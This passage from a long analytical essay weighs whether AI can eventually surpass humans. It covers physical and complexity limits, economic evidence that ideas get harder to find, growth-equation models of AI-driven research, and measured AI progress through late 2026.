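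Landauer's limit also restricts only the amount of computing per joule, so people who want more computing can use more power. The world uses about 20 trillion watts, enough to run a trillion human brains. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent system should at least outperform tens of thousands of experts working together on a single problem for ten years. The brains of ten thousand experts use about 17.5 gigawatt-hours in that time, which a large power station generates in less than a day.

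Two other physical limits are even more remote. Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation is about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of matter. The Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information fits into a region of given size and energy, is about 10⁴² bits for something with the size and mass of a human brain, which has perhaps 10¹⁵ connections between its neurons.

### What faster thought can buy

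Harris imagines a machine that thinks a million times faster than people and does 20,000 years of work in a week. A factor of a million is reasonable for the speed of the components. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second, and light is 2.5 million times faster. But a program may need so many more steps than a brain to produce the same thought that it would think slowly even on fast hardware.

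The speed of light also limits how large a fast mind can be. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel through 20,000 kilometres of optical fibre to the other side of the world. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience this as a delay of 28 hours. It would have to either be compact, which would make it harder to cool, or spend most of its time waiting for signals from its distant parts.

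An AI system would also have to wait for processes in the outside world. Genewein and colleagues include this among the limits on any intelligence, because a researcher can't speed up an experiment on an organism, an economy or the weather unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace it. Suppose a project takes a year, of which 90% is thinking and 10% is waiting for cells to grow. If the thinking becomes a million times faster, the project still takes about five weeks, which is only about ten times faster overall. The project could become half a million times faster only if the original year included no more than about half a minute of waiting.

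Harris's figure is therefore most believable for mathematics and programming, which involve little waiting for experiments, and least believable for medicine. Better reasoners could shorten the wait by choosing more informative experiments and running many at once. Slow experiments delay results for people and machines alike, so they don't prevent machines from doing the intellectual part of the work better than people.

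Ord estimates that one round of AI improvement takes seconds if it only rearranges the software around a model, months if it involves training a new model, and decades if it requires a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology. He doubts that any of these times can shrink to zero. Still, if every round brings the same percentage gain, growth eventually becomes exponential, which is far more than the "any progress" argument requires.

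### Problems that stay hard for everyone

Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the work needed to solve it grows too quickly with its size for any realistic computer to keep up. If every added item doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only twenty more items in the same time. Predicting a chaotic system is hard for a similar reason, because small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the errors double every two days, measuring a million times more precisely extends the forecast by about forty days. Ord adds that even a perfect reasoner could lose a sufficiently unbalanced game, and it would still need experiments to learn about the world.

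Humans face all of these limits too. Nobody can solve large intractable problems in their head, so intractability alone gives no reason to expect AI progress to stop at the human level. It does suggest that superintelligence would be less powerful than people sometimes imagine.

Such limits could still defeat the argument if humans had already reached them in most intellectual work, because superintelligence would then be impossible however long progress continued. Noughts and crosses is an example of such a limit. A competent adult already plays it perfectly, so no machine will ever beat one. Chess turned out to have a ceiling far above the best human players. Forecasting politics ten years ahead may be closer to noughts and crosses, since the best human forecasters might already be near the limit of what anyone could predict. The definition of superintelligence allows for some tasks of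 this kind because it covers only *nearly* all intellectual work.

The limits from complexity theory are also weaker than they sound. Genewein and colleagues note that these limits often describe the worst case, while approximate methods do well on the cases that come up in practice. Many of the limits also depend on unproven conjectures. The most famous is P ≠ NP, which says that a computer can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it. According to *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, AI and other advances already provide most of the practical benefits people would have hoped for if P equalled NP, without breaking encryption. AI systems have also produced candidate refutations of a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which underlies many other claims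 that particular problems are hard to solve.

### An upper bound on intelligence

Theorists have described what the most intelligent possible agent would be like. The Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use, defines intelligence as average performance over all tasks that a computer could set, with simpler tasks counting for more. AIXI, a mathematical construction by Marcus Hutter, a co-author of the paper, has the highest possible score, though other agents may do better in a particular environment. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, starts by giving simpler hypotheses more weight, adjusts the weights as evidence comes in, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

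No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation it requires is uncomputable, so intelligence has a ceiling on this measure. Programs can approximate AIXI more closely as they get more computing power, though the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal gain.

We can't tell from the theory how far humans are below the ceiling, because nobody can compute a human's score either. We also can't tell how much of the gap a real machine could close. Genewein and colleagues find some theoretical support for the idea that today's methods could lead to superintelligence without hitting a fundamental obstacle, because training a large model to predict text can be seen as a limited version of what AIXI does. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and note that current systems are still weak at continuous learning and robust planning.

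### A claimed proof that machines cannot learn to be like humans

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), most of them cognitive scientists, claim to have found a hard limit below the human level. They accept that the mind is a kind of computation, but argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that producing a human-like mind by machine learning is intractable. If they are right, waiting longer won't help. Suppose the work doubles with every bit needed to describe a situation. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, situations of 100 bits would take about 40,000 years, and situations of 200 bits about 5 × 10³⁴ years. Real situations take far more than 200 bits to describe.

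In the thought experiment, an engineer, Dr Ingenia, has perfect data, with as many examples as needed of situations and what a human might do in them. The engineer may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, to produce a program that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. The program must be no longer than some fixed length, and the engineer only has to succeed some of the time. The program's advantage over chance may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/nᵈ, where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation and d is a constant.

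The proof that this is intractable goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose some method solves the engineer's problem quickly, meaning that the time it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of n.
2. Now take a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which.
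3. Give these samples to the learning method as if they were situations and human behaviours, and test the resulting program on new samples. If it beats guessing, a good program exists. If it keeps failing after many attempts, none does.
4. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that the problem is intractable, given standard assumptions about complexity. So the method in step 1 can't exist.

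Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that we are astronomically unlikely to build anything like a human mind in the next few decades, and that current systems are "decoys" that must go wrong in exponentially many situations.

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in step 3. A method for learning human behaviour only has to work on human behaviour, but step 3 requires it to work on whatever samples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, even if they resemble nothing a person would do. The proof uses the same symbol for both kinds of data, which hides the switch. Its only restriction is that a computer must be able to generate the samples quickly, so they could be, for example, the output of cryptographic functions designed to look random. The proof establishes that no fast method can learn every pattern of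 this kind, which computer scientists have known in roughly that form since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof is flawed by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step works as before, so the proof would also show that computers can't learn to classify these photographs, which they learned to do in 2012, or even to tell bright images from dark ones.

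A related result explains why so much depends on the choice of data. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) restates the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all learning algorithms have the same expected error when one averages evenly over every possible task. A learner succeeds only because its built-in assumptions suit the tasks it actually meets. This applies to children as much as to machines. A proof that allows arbitrary data has removed the one thing that makes learning possible for anybody. The theorem also cuts against loose talk of general intelligence, since every learner is general only over some range of tasks. (AIXI escapes it by giving simple environments more weight.)

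One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour must include patterns that are impossible to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that people do this for arbitrary algorithms. Even if they did, their written intermediate steps would be part of the data and could make learning much easier. Leaving those steps out would be like asking a machine to predict someone's encrypted messages without the key, which is impossible but not a test of intelligence.

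The conclusion therefore rests on the assumption that whatever can learn human behaviour could also learn any other pattern that a computer can generate quickly. Nobody has given a good reason to believe this. Guerzhoy's rebuttal, published in 2026 in the same journal as the original paper, invalidates the proof that human behaviour can't be learned but, as he acknowledges, doesn't prove that it can.

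Even a repaired proof would not address superintelligence, because it counts the engineer's program as successful when it does what a human might do. Stockfish often plays moves that no human would consider, and this standard would count them as failures. Superintelligent machines have to do better than people, and they could do so while being very unlike them.

Evolution also poses a problem for claims of intractability. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that if no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human-level language, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place on Earth. He would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP. This argument is strong against the claim that human-level intelligence is intractable by every route. It is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem concerns learning from examples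 of human behaviour, and evolution did not rely on such examples.

### Hard steps and impossible ones

Even if physics permits superintelligence and no proof rules it out, people might never build it. Bostrom's reply, that a long series of feasible steps only takes time, depends heavily on what "feasible" means. If each step costs twice as much as the one before, the fortieth costs about 550 billion times as much as the first. Every step is possible in principle, but eventually nobody can afford the next one. Bostrom's claim holds if resources grow at least as fast as the costs, or if later discoveries make the remaining steps cheaper.

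He allows an exception for complex, error-intolerant systems that engineers can't build by trial and error. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave reasons to take this seriously in *Normal Accidents*, arguing that safety mechanisms often backfire because the complexity they add creates new ways to fail. Bostrom gives the example of hiring more guards for a site, which raises the chance that one of them is working for the attackers. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has argued that software development has run into its own complexity barrier. Bostrom considers all these arguments problematic.

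Human-level intelligence can't belong to the exception, because evolution produced it by trial and error alone, and every ancestor had to survive and reproduce. Neural networks don't look like an exception either. Training is a form of trial and error that makes small changes to billions of numbers and keeps the changes that reduce the network's error. A trained network usually keeps working if someone deletes a few of its connections, whereas deleting a few characters from an ordinary program often breaks it.

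There is less reason for confidence above the human level, because evolution offers no example of a path that continues further. Trial and error also needs a way to tell better attempts from worse ones. The result of the game does this in chess, but in law or political strategy the judges would at first be human, and they may be unable to recognize an answer better than their own.

### Limits that come before the physical ones

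Ord's full list of places where progress might stop ranges from the limits of intelligence to the limits of the first AI system that tries to improve itself.

| What sets the limit | Why progress might stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can't predict everything |
| Resources | The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow |
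| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may waste most of the computing power it uses |
| Training data | Much of what people know is hard to put into words or depends on context |
| The starting system | The first self-improving AI may be unable to find the next improvement |

The limits on intelligence and on resources are permanent, but nothing suggests that they lie below the threshold for superhuman systems. Other limits could lie above or below it, though a better method might get past them.

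Brains show that some hardware and some algorithm can reach human level, though not necessarily exceed it, on 20 watts and without much text. A child hears something like a hundred million words by adolescence, while Genewein and colleagues mention training collections of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A shortage of data may well stop methods that learn as inefficiently as today's, but it can't stop every method from reaching human level.

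The last limit in Ord's list, that an AI system may become unable to improve itself any further, is a problem mainly for people who expect an intelligence explosion, because human engineers can still work on the system. Ord also mentions a less obvious way to get stuck: a system could become so large and complicated that each addition strains the rest. More engineers might not help then, and they might have to start again with a simpler design.

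## Evidence from the economics of research: diminishing returns

Economists have tried to measure how much more research it takes to keep a technology improving as it matures. The best-known figures come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that research effort rose substantially across industries, products and firms while research productivity fell sharply.

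"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of whatever the research improves, divided by the number of researchers. If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2% a year, and twenty years later it takes 200 researchers to get the same 2%, research productivity has halved. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of such workers the money would hire.

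### Chips, crops, drugs and the whole economy

Chip makers kept up with Moore's law for decades, but by 2014 each doubling of the transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Someone who looked only at the chips would have seen steady progress. A steady trend in AI could depend on growing effort in the same way, and it would slow if the effort stopped growing.

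US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. According to the *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019), research productivity for these crops fell by 2% to 9% a year, except that it rose for cotton on one of two measures.

The number of new drugs that US regulators approve each year has shown little trend since 1970, although research effort rose ninefold. Research productivity fell to an eleventh of its 1970 level by 2007, then recovered to a fifth by 2014. For particular diseases, Bloom and colleagues measured effort by the number of scientific articles or clinical trials, and results by years of life saved. This differs from their other measures, as an OECD essay points out, but it also shows a constant amount of research bringing steadily smaller gains.

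For the US economy as a whole, the result of research is growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain. Research productivity fell by about 4% a year between 1930 and 2015, halving about every 17 years.

As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able. If so, the graduate wage understates what a researcher of constant quality costs, which makes research effort look larger than it is and the fall in productivity look steeper. To allow for this in the figures for crops and for the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with wages growing one percentage point a year faster, and got broadly similar results.

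### Disputes over the measure

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the website of an American economic think tank, makes a more basic criticism by questioning why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so if research productivity is measured by the number of transistors each researcher added to a chip per year, it rose about 165,000-fold. This objection does not apply to the drug figures, which count new drugs rather than percentage growth.

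In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) found that American firms' patents per unit of research spending rose over four decades. When they controlled for growth in patents, they found that firms' average growth had declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* offers a related explanation for the slow productivity growth of the past fifty years, suggesting that ideas may have become harder to sell.

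If the difficulty lies in selling ideas, the economy's record gives less reason to expect AI research to run out of them. But a patent counts as one idea whether it covers a new kind of engine or a better bottle cap, so the number of patents could grow while the average patent contributed less. Against that, Fort and colleagues found a fairly steady relationship between a firm's growth in patents and its growth in productivity. The dispute is still open for the economy as a whole. It matters less for chips, because engineers could measure the product directly without counting patents.

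A forum post, *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, accepts that exponential growth requires exponentially growing inputs, but adds that people also get better at finding ideas and put more resources into looking for them. Growth depends on the balance between these effects, and over the long run of history it has accelerated. However, much of that acceleration came from population growth. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years population and the economy grew at rates roughly proportional to the size of the population at the time.

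### The growth equation

Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, put these effects into an equation in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, note that economists first used it for the productivity of whole economies and have since applied it to computing hardware, agriculture and medicine. It reads:

growth rate of A = θ × N^λ ÷ A^β

A is the level of the technology and N is the number of researchers. θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

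The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. If λ is 3/4, doubling the number of researchers raises growth by only 68%, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the growth rate for a given number of researchers falls by a factor of 2^β. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find, and a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth. If β is 3, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate for a given number of researchers to an eighth.

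The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, says that a β of about 3 fits a range of the case studies if there is no duplication, and a β of about 2 if λ is 3/4.

Suppose there is no duplication, β is 3, and the first doubling of A takes 7 years with a constant number of researchers. The equation implies that A³ rises in proportion to all the research done so far. If A starts at 1, A³ has to rise from 1 to 8 for the first doubling, from 8 to 64 for the second and from 64 to 512 for the third. These steps take 7, 56 and 448 years' worth of work at the starting level of effort. The calendar time depends on how the number of researchers changes. The table assumes that changes in effort compound continuously.

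| Research effort | Years to reach 2 times the starting level | 4 times | 8 times | 1,024 times (ten doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7 | 63 | 511 | 1.07 billion |
| Grows 10% a year | 5.3 | 20 | 40 | 185 |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 7.3 | 99 | never | never |

With constant effort, A grows without limit, so the "any progress" argument is valid in this case. But it is useless if the threshold is ten doublings away, because reaching it would take more than a billion years, which is about as long as astronomers expect Earth to stay habitable. The slowdown disappears if the technology is measured by A³, which rises by exactly one unit a year forever. That is the steady progress Harris's argument needs, but the threshold would be more than a billion units away.

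The result is highly sensitive to β. If β is 1, ten doublings take about 7,200 years. In their appendix, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at only 0.2 for chips, which would cut the time to 141 years, and as high as 6.4 for corn. The value also depends on what one measures, since a β of 3 for some quantity becomes 1.5 for its square. One therefore cannot apply the value for the whole economy to AI capability.

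If effort grows exponentially, A also grows exponentially, at a third of the rate. In the table's example, A eventually doubles every 21 years. But by the tenth doubling, effort has grown 107-million-fold. A project that began with 10,000 researchers would need about a trillion, more than a hundred times the number of people alive. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have recently grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, much faster than 10%. At that rate, a workforce of 10,000 would grow to include everyone on Earth in about sixteen years.

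### When the number of researchers falls

If effort shrinks by 1% a year, all future research adds up to only 100 years of work at the starting level. The first two doublings of A need 63 years of such work and the third needs another 448, so A doubles twice but never a third time. It approaches a limit of about 4.7 times its starting level (the cube root of 101). The shrinking gains create this ceiling even though research never stops and no natural law limits the technology.

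Jones derived the formula for this ceiling because he thinks the world's population may well shrink. A stable population needs slightly more than two children per woman, and the United Nations figures he uses are 1.8 for the United States and 1.7 for China and for high-income countries on average. He calculates that if productivity initially grew by 1% a year and population fell by 1% a year, income per person would level off at 60% to 90% above its present level, "for a population that vanishes". He calls this the Empty Planet result.

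Even in a version of the model where ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0), income per person levels off at about 170% above the present level. With the numbers in the table, 100 years of effort at 7 years per doubling would produce about fourteen doublings, so the ceiling would be roughly 20,000 times the starting level. Whether that is high enough for superintelligence depends on where the threshold is.

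A small population is much less of a problem than a shrinking one. Jones points out that a constant population, however small, keeps producing new ideas, so living standards rise without bound, though more and more slowly.

This is a difficulty for Bostrom's conjecture, which requires only that research efforts do not "effectively cease". If the stream of sand into his box thins by 1% a year, it never stops, but the total amount of sand is finite and may not fill the box. Bostrom could answer that such a decline counts as effectively ceasing, but the conjecture would then require that effort does not dwindle in this way, which is a stronger condition than that it continues. Harris's choice between continued progress and catastrophe also leaves out this possibility, since people having fewer children is not the kind of catastrophe he lists.

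The number of researchers can grow for a while in a shrinking population if a larger share of people go into research. India, China and other countries could train many more scientists than they do now. But the share can't exceed 100%, so in the long run human research effort follows population.

### Thorstad's case against fast growth

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* is the most detailed philosophical argument against superintelligence based on diminishing returns. The singularity hypothesis is that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, through a sustained period of accelerating growth. Thorstad is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence.

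His argument is therefore about speed. He calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and treats this as far too slow for an intelligence explosion. He contrasts this with a model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Even the slower growth is compatible with the claim that AI will eventually become superhuman, because that claim sets no deadline.

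One of Thorstad's five reasons to doubt rapid growth is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. To illustrate the danger of extending a curve, he cites a 1960 model of world population that fitted the past well but predicted an infinite population by 2026. This reason is much weaker against the slow version, which doesn't need an accelerating curve. It still has some force, because the slow version extrapolates from past improvement to levels that no machine has reached.

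Another reason is that ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The fish near the surface are caught first, and the ones left are deeper and warier. Besides chips and drugs, he cites agricultural research in developed countries, where spending rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991 while growth in yields per acre dropped by 15%. He adds that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, but do threaten research meant to improve AI by many orders of magnitude. The objection therefore applies to slow progress too, since it concerns how far AI must improve as well as how fast. As the table shows, two doublings can be achievable in practice when ten are not.

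Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, because the parts of an algorithm that engineers can't speed up hold back the rest, much as slow experiments hold back a fast thinker. A temporary bottleneck only delays progress, so it doesn't undermine the slow version of the argument, but a permanent one could limit how far progress goes. It is hard to show that a particular bottleneck is permanent, and Thorstad's examples, such as the time it takes to build chip factories and mine materials, mostly cause delays.

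Much the same is true of his fourth reason, physical constraints. He cites the slowing of Moore's law to argue that energy, capital and the size of atoms will limit growth. This matters for arguments that depend on hardware improving at its old pace, but the limits on computing itself are much too remote to prevent machines from surpassing people.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that computing power used for chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. Sustained linear improvement would be enough for the "any progress" argument, but it took exponentially growing resources, which can't keep growing that way forever. If each equal gain requires multiplying computing power by ten, five more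 gains require multiplying it by 100,000. Once computing power grows only linearly, performance grows only logarithmically, which is unbounded but very slow. This is probably Thorstad's strongest objection to the slow version, though it assumes that the methods stay about as efficient as they are.

The difficulty of keeping up with a large body of knowledge is one cause of falling research productivity, and Thorstad concedes that AI researchers would handle it better than people. But he argues that they would still face fishing-out, because it is a feature of problems and not of the agents working on them. Once the easier ideas have been found, the remaining ones are harder for any researcher to find. He is right about this, but the growth equation has a term for the number of researchers as well as one for difficulty, and AI could increase that number enormously.

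### AI systems as researchers

For most of history, better technology fed more people, and some of those people improved technology further. Falling birth rates break this loop. AI systems that do research could restore it, because research would then increase the supply of researchers directly.

Ord explains that economists adapt the growth equation to this case by letting A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that the amount of AI labour is A times the available computing power. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each doubling comes sooner than the last, even with a fixed stock of chips. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if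 β is larger, growth slows.

With the values used earlier (λ of 1, β of 3), progress still slows when AI systems do the research, but much less than it would without them. From the same starting rate, each doubling takes four times as long as the last instead of eight times, and ten doublings take about 1.6 million years instead of a billion.

AI software may well be easier to improve than the whole economy. The ratio of λ to β, which researchers call the returns to software research, measures how many times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, estimates this ratio at 1.07. The estimate divides the recent yearly growth in AI software efficiency, about 0.92 on a logarithmic scale (a factor of 2.5), by the yearly growth in research staff,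 0.86 (a factor of 2.4).

Earlier estimates come from Erdil and colleagues, from Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Daniel Eth and Davidson give only a range of 1 to 4.

| Estimate by | Type of software | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
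| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

All but one of these ranges include 1, the value that divides acceleration from slowdown. Returns below 1 rule out an explosion, but a program can still become superhuman. Chess has the lowest central estimate, yet it is the standard example of a task at which machines have far surpassed humans.

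The uncertainty matters differently for whether AI eventually becomes superhuman than for how soon. If the number of researchers stopped growing now and AI gave them no help, Tadepalli's central estimate implies that a thousandfold gain in efficiency would take about 760 years, assuming no duplication of work, compared with 7.5 years at the recent pace. The ends of his range give 17 years and almost 6 million years. If AI systems instead took over all the research, starting with as much labour as people supply now and multiplying as they became more efficient, the longest time would fall to about 10,000 years.

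### Two conditions for an explosion

In models of this kind, an efficiency gain only increases the number of researchers. Ord remarks that they describe a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli objects that in the standard model, enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do.

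In his model, AI can improve in two ways. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Progress can keep accelerating with fixed computing power and a fixed human staff only if both improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit how much research output can grow. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well one task can substitute for another, unlimited AI labour would raise output about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do nine-tenths. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, so the total supply of labour doesn't increase.

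Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, by combining the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete with the distribution of task lengths in a set of software and research tasks. Capability therefore looks fast enough, while efficiency is borderline. He drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The result depends heavily on how quickly AI is becoming more efficient, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

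The data are also rough. The figures for staff growth mostly start in late 2022, but his main evidence on efficiency covers only April 2024 to November 2025. Researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data. And the model always leaves some tasks to humans, so it can't represent research done entirely by AI. In the model, an AI system that chose research directions better than any human would count only as an efficient one.

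A median draw gives a limiting return of 0.99, just below the threshold for an explosion. The difference between 0.99 and 1.07 doesn't matter for the "any progress" argument. At 0.99, each doubling of the total research done lowers the growth rate by only 0.7% in the long run. Technology in Tadepalli's model rises without limit even when both conditions fail, which follows from the standard equation.

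### Computing power and the length of each round

Tadepalli's model counts the computing power that runs the AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments. If testing a new idea means training a large model, a million AI researchers sharing the computers of a thousand researchers may spend most of their time waiting to use them.

In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far research labour can replace computing power in AI research. According to Tadepalli, the estimates range from not at all to easily, which covers both sides of the dispute. If labour can't replace experiments at all, extra AI researchers add nothing once the computers are fully in use. But if researchers can easily make do with less computing power, by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones, a shortage of computers needn't stop an intelligence explosion.

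In an intermediate case, labour and experimental computing power start out equally important, and replacing one with the other is as difficult as Tadepalli assumes it is for research tasks. Even unlimited AI labour would then only triple research output, which would rule out a lasting acceleration on fixed hardware. Research effort would again be effectively constant, though three times as large, so ten doublings with a β of 3 would take about 360 million years instead of a billion.

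But hardware is fixed only in the short run. Tadepalli holds it constant because people who worry about an explosion have a short period in mind. Over decades, companies can build more chips and power stations, and AI systems may help them do it. A shortage of computing power is therefore a much better objection to an explosion within a year or two than to superintelligence eventually.

Time is a separate constraint, as Ord shows with a toy model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems do the research that doubles computer speeds, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, because somebody has to build and test the chips, the first four take three years and nine months,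 and each later one takes three months. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast, and their speed then grows sixteenfold each year.

Ord expects a minimum of this kind and describes how an explosion might then proceed. Growth starts at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI shortens each round, continues exponentially at the pace of machines, and then flattens out.

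## Evidence from measured AI progress

By December 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. That autumn Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, gave leading models tasks from its own staff's work, and no model met its standard for an employee on any task. AI is therefore already superhuman at some intellectual work and worse than an ordinary professional at other work.

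### How fast AI has improved

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. No single test is useful for long, because weak models fail nearly every question on a hard test and strong models correctly answer nearly every question on an easy one. Epoch statistically estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the known results. It can then compare models that never took the same test, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

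According to Epoch's September 2026 trend analysis, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from the previous high of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the usual pace, a five-point gain takes about four months, but the two models came out about two months apart. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is just one data point. The gain is probably not noise, since Epoch is 99% sure that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which was only three points lower in October figures (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

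METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by time horizon, which is easier to interpret. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon doubled about every five months.

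METR can no longer measure the newest models this way. *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?* (Ballerano, 2026) explains that METR's tests stop giving reliable figures above 16 hours because the best models succeed at nearly all of its long tasks. The 16-hour limit comes from the tests, so the models' true horizons may be much longer. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

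Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The gain in time horizon from GPT-4 to o1 took 21 months and was mostly in the easy range. The gain from o1 to GPT-5 took 8 months and was in the harder range, so progress was probably speeding up more than the time horizons suggest.

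### What AI does better than people, and what it does worse

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved 372 long-standing mathematical problems within weeks. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, reports that these included 90 of the top 500 open problems on one list, and that each solution took about three hours of computing on average. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during this wave of AI results, compared with a previous record of four in a full year.

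These results make AI superhuman at proving clearly stated conjectures. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, so the model failed at more than nine in ten. But people hadn't solved those problems either, so the failures don't put the model below human level. OpenAI didn't publish the failures, so it's hard to tell what kinds of problem the model still can't solve.

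Mathematicians also do more than prove theorems. In an open letter, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, warned that using open problems to test AI could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding.

Epoch tested AI models on its own staff's work, where success is harder to define. The October round gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project and drafting a short article. Graders used a checklist of what Epoch expects from an employee, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

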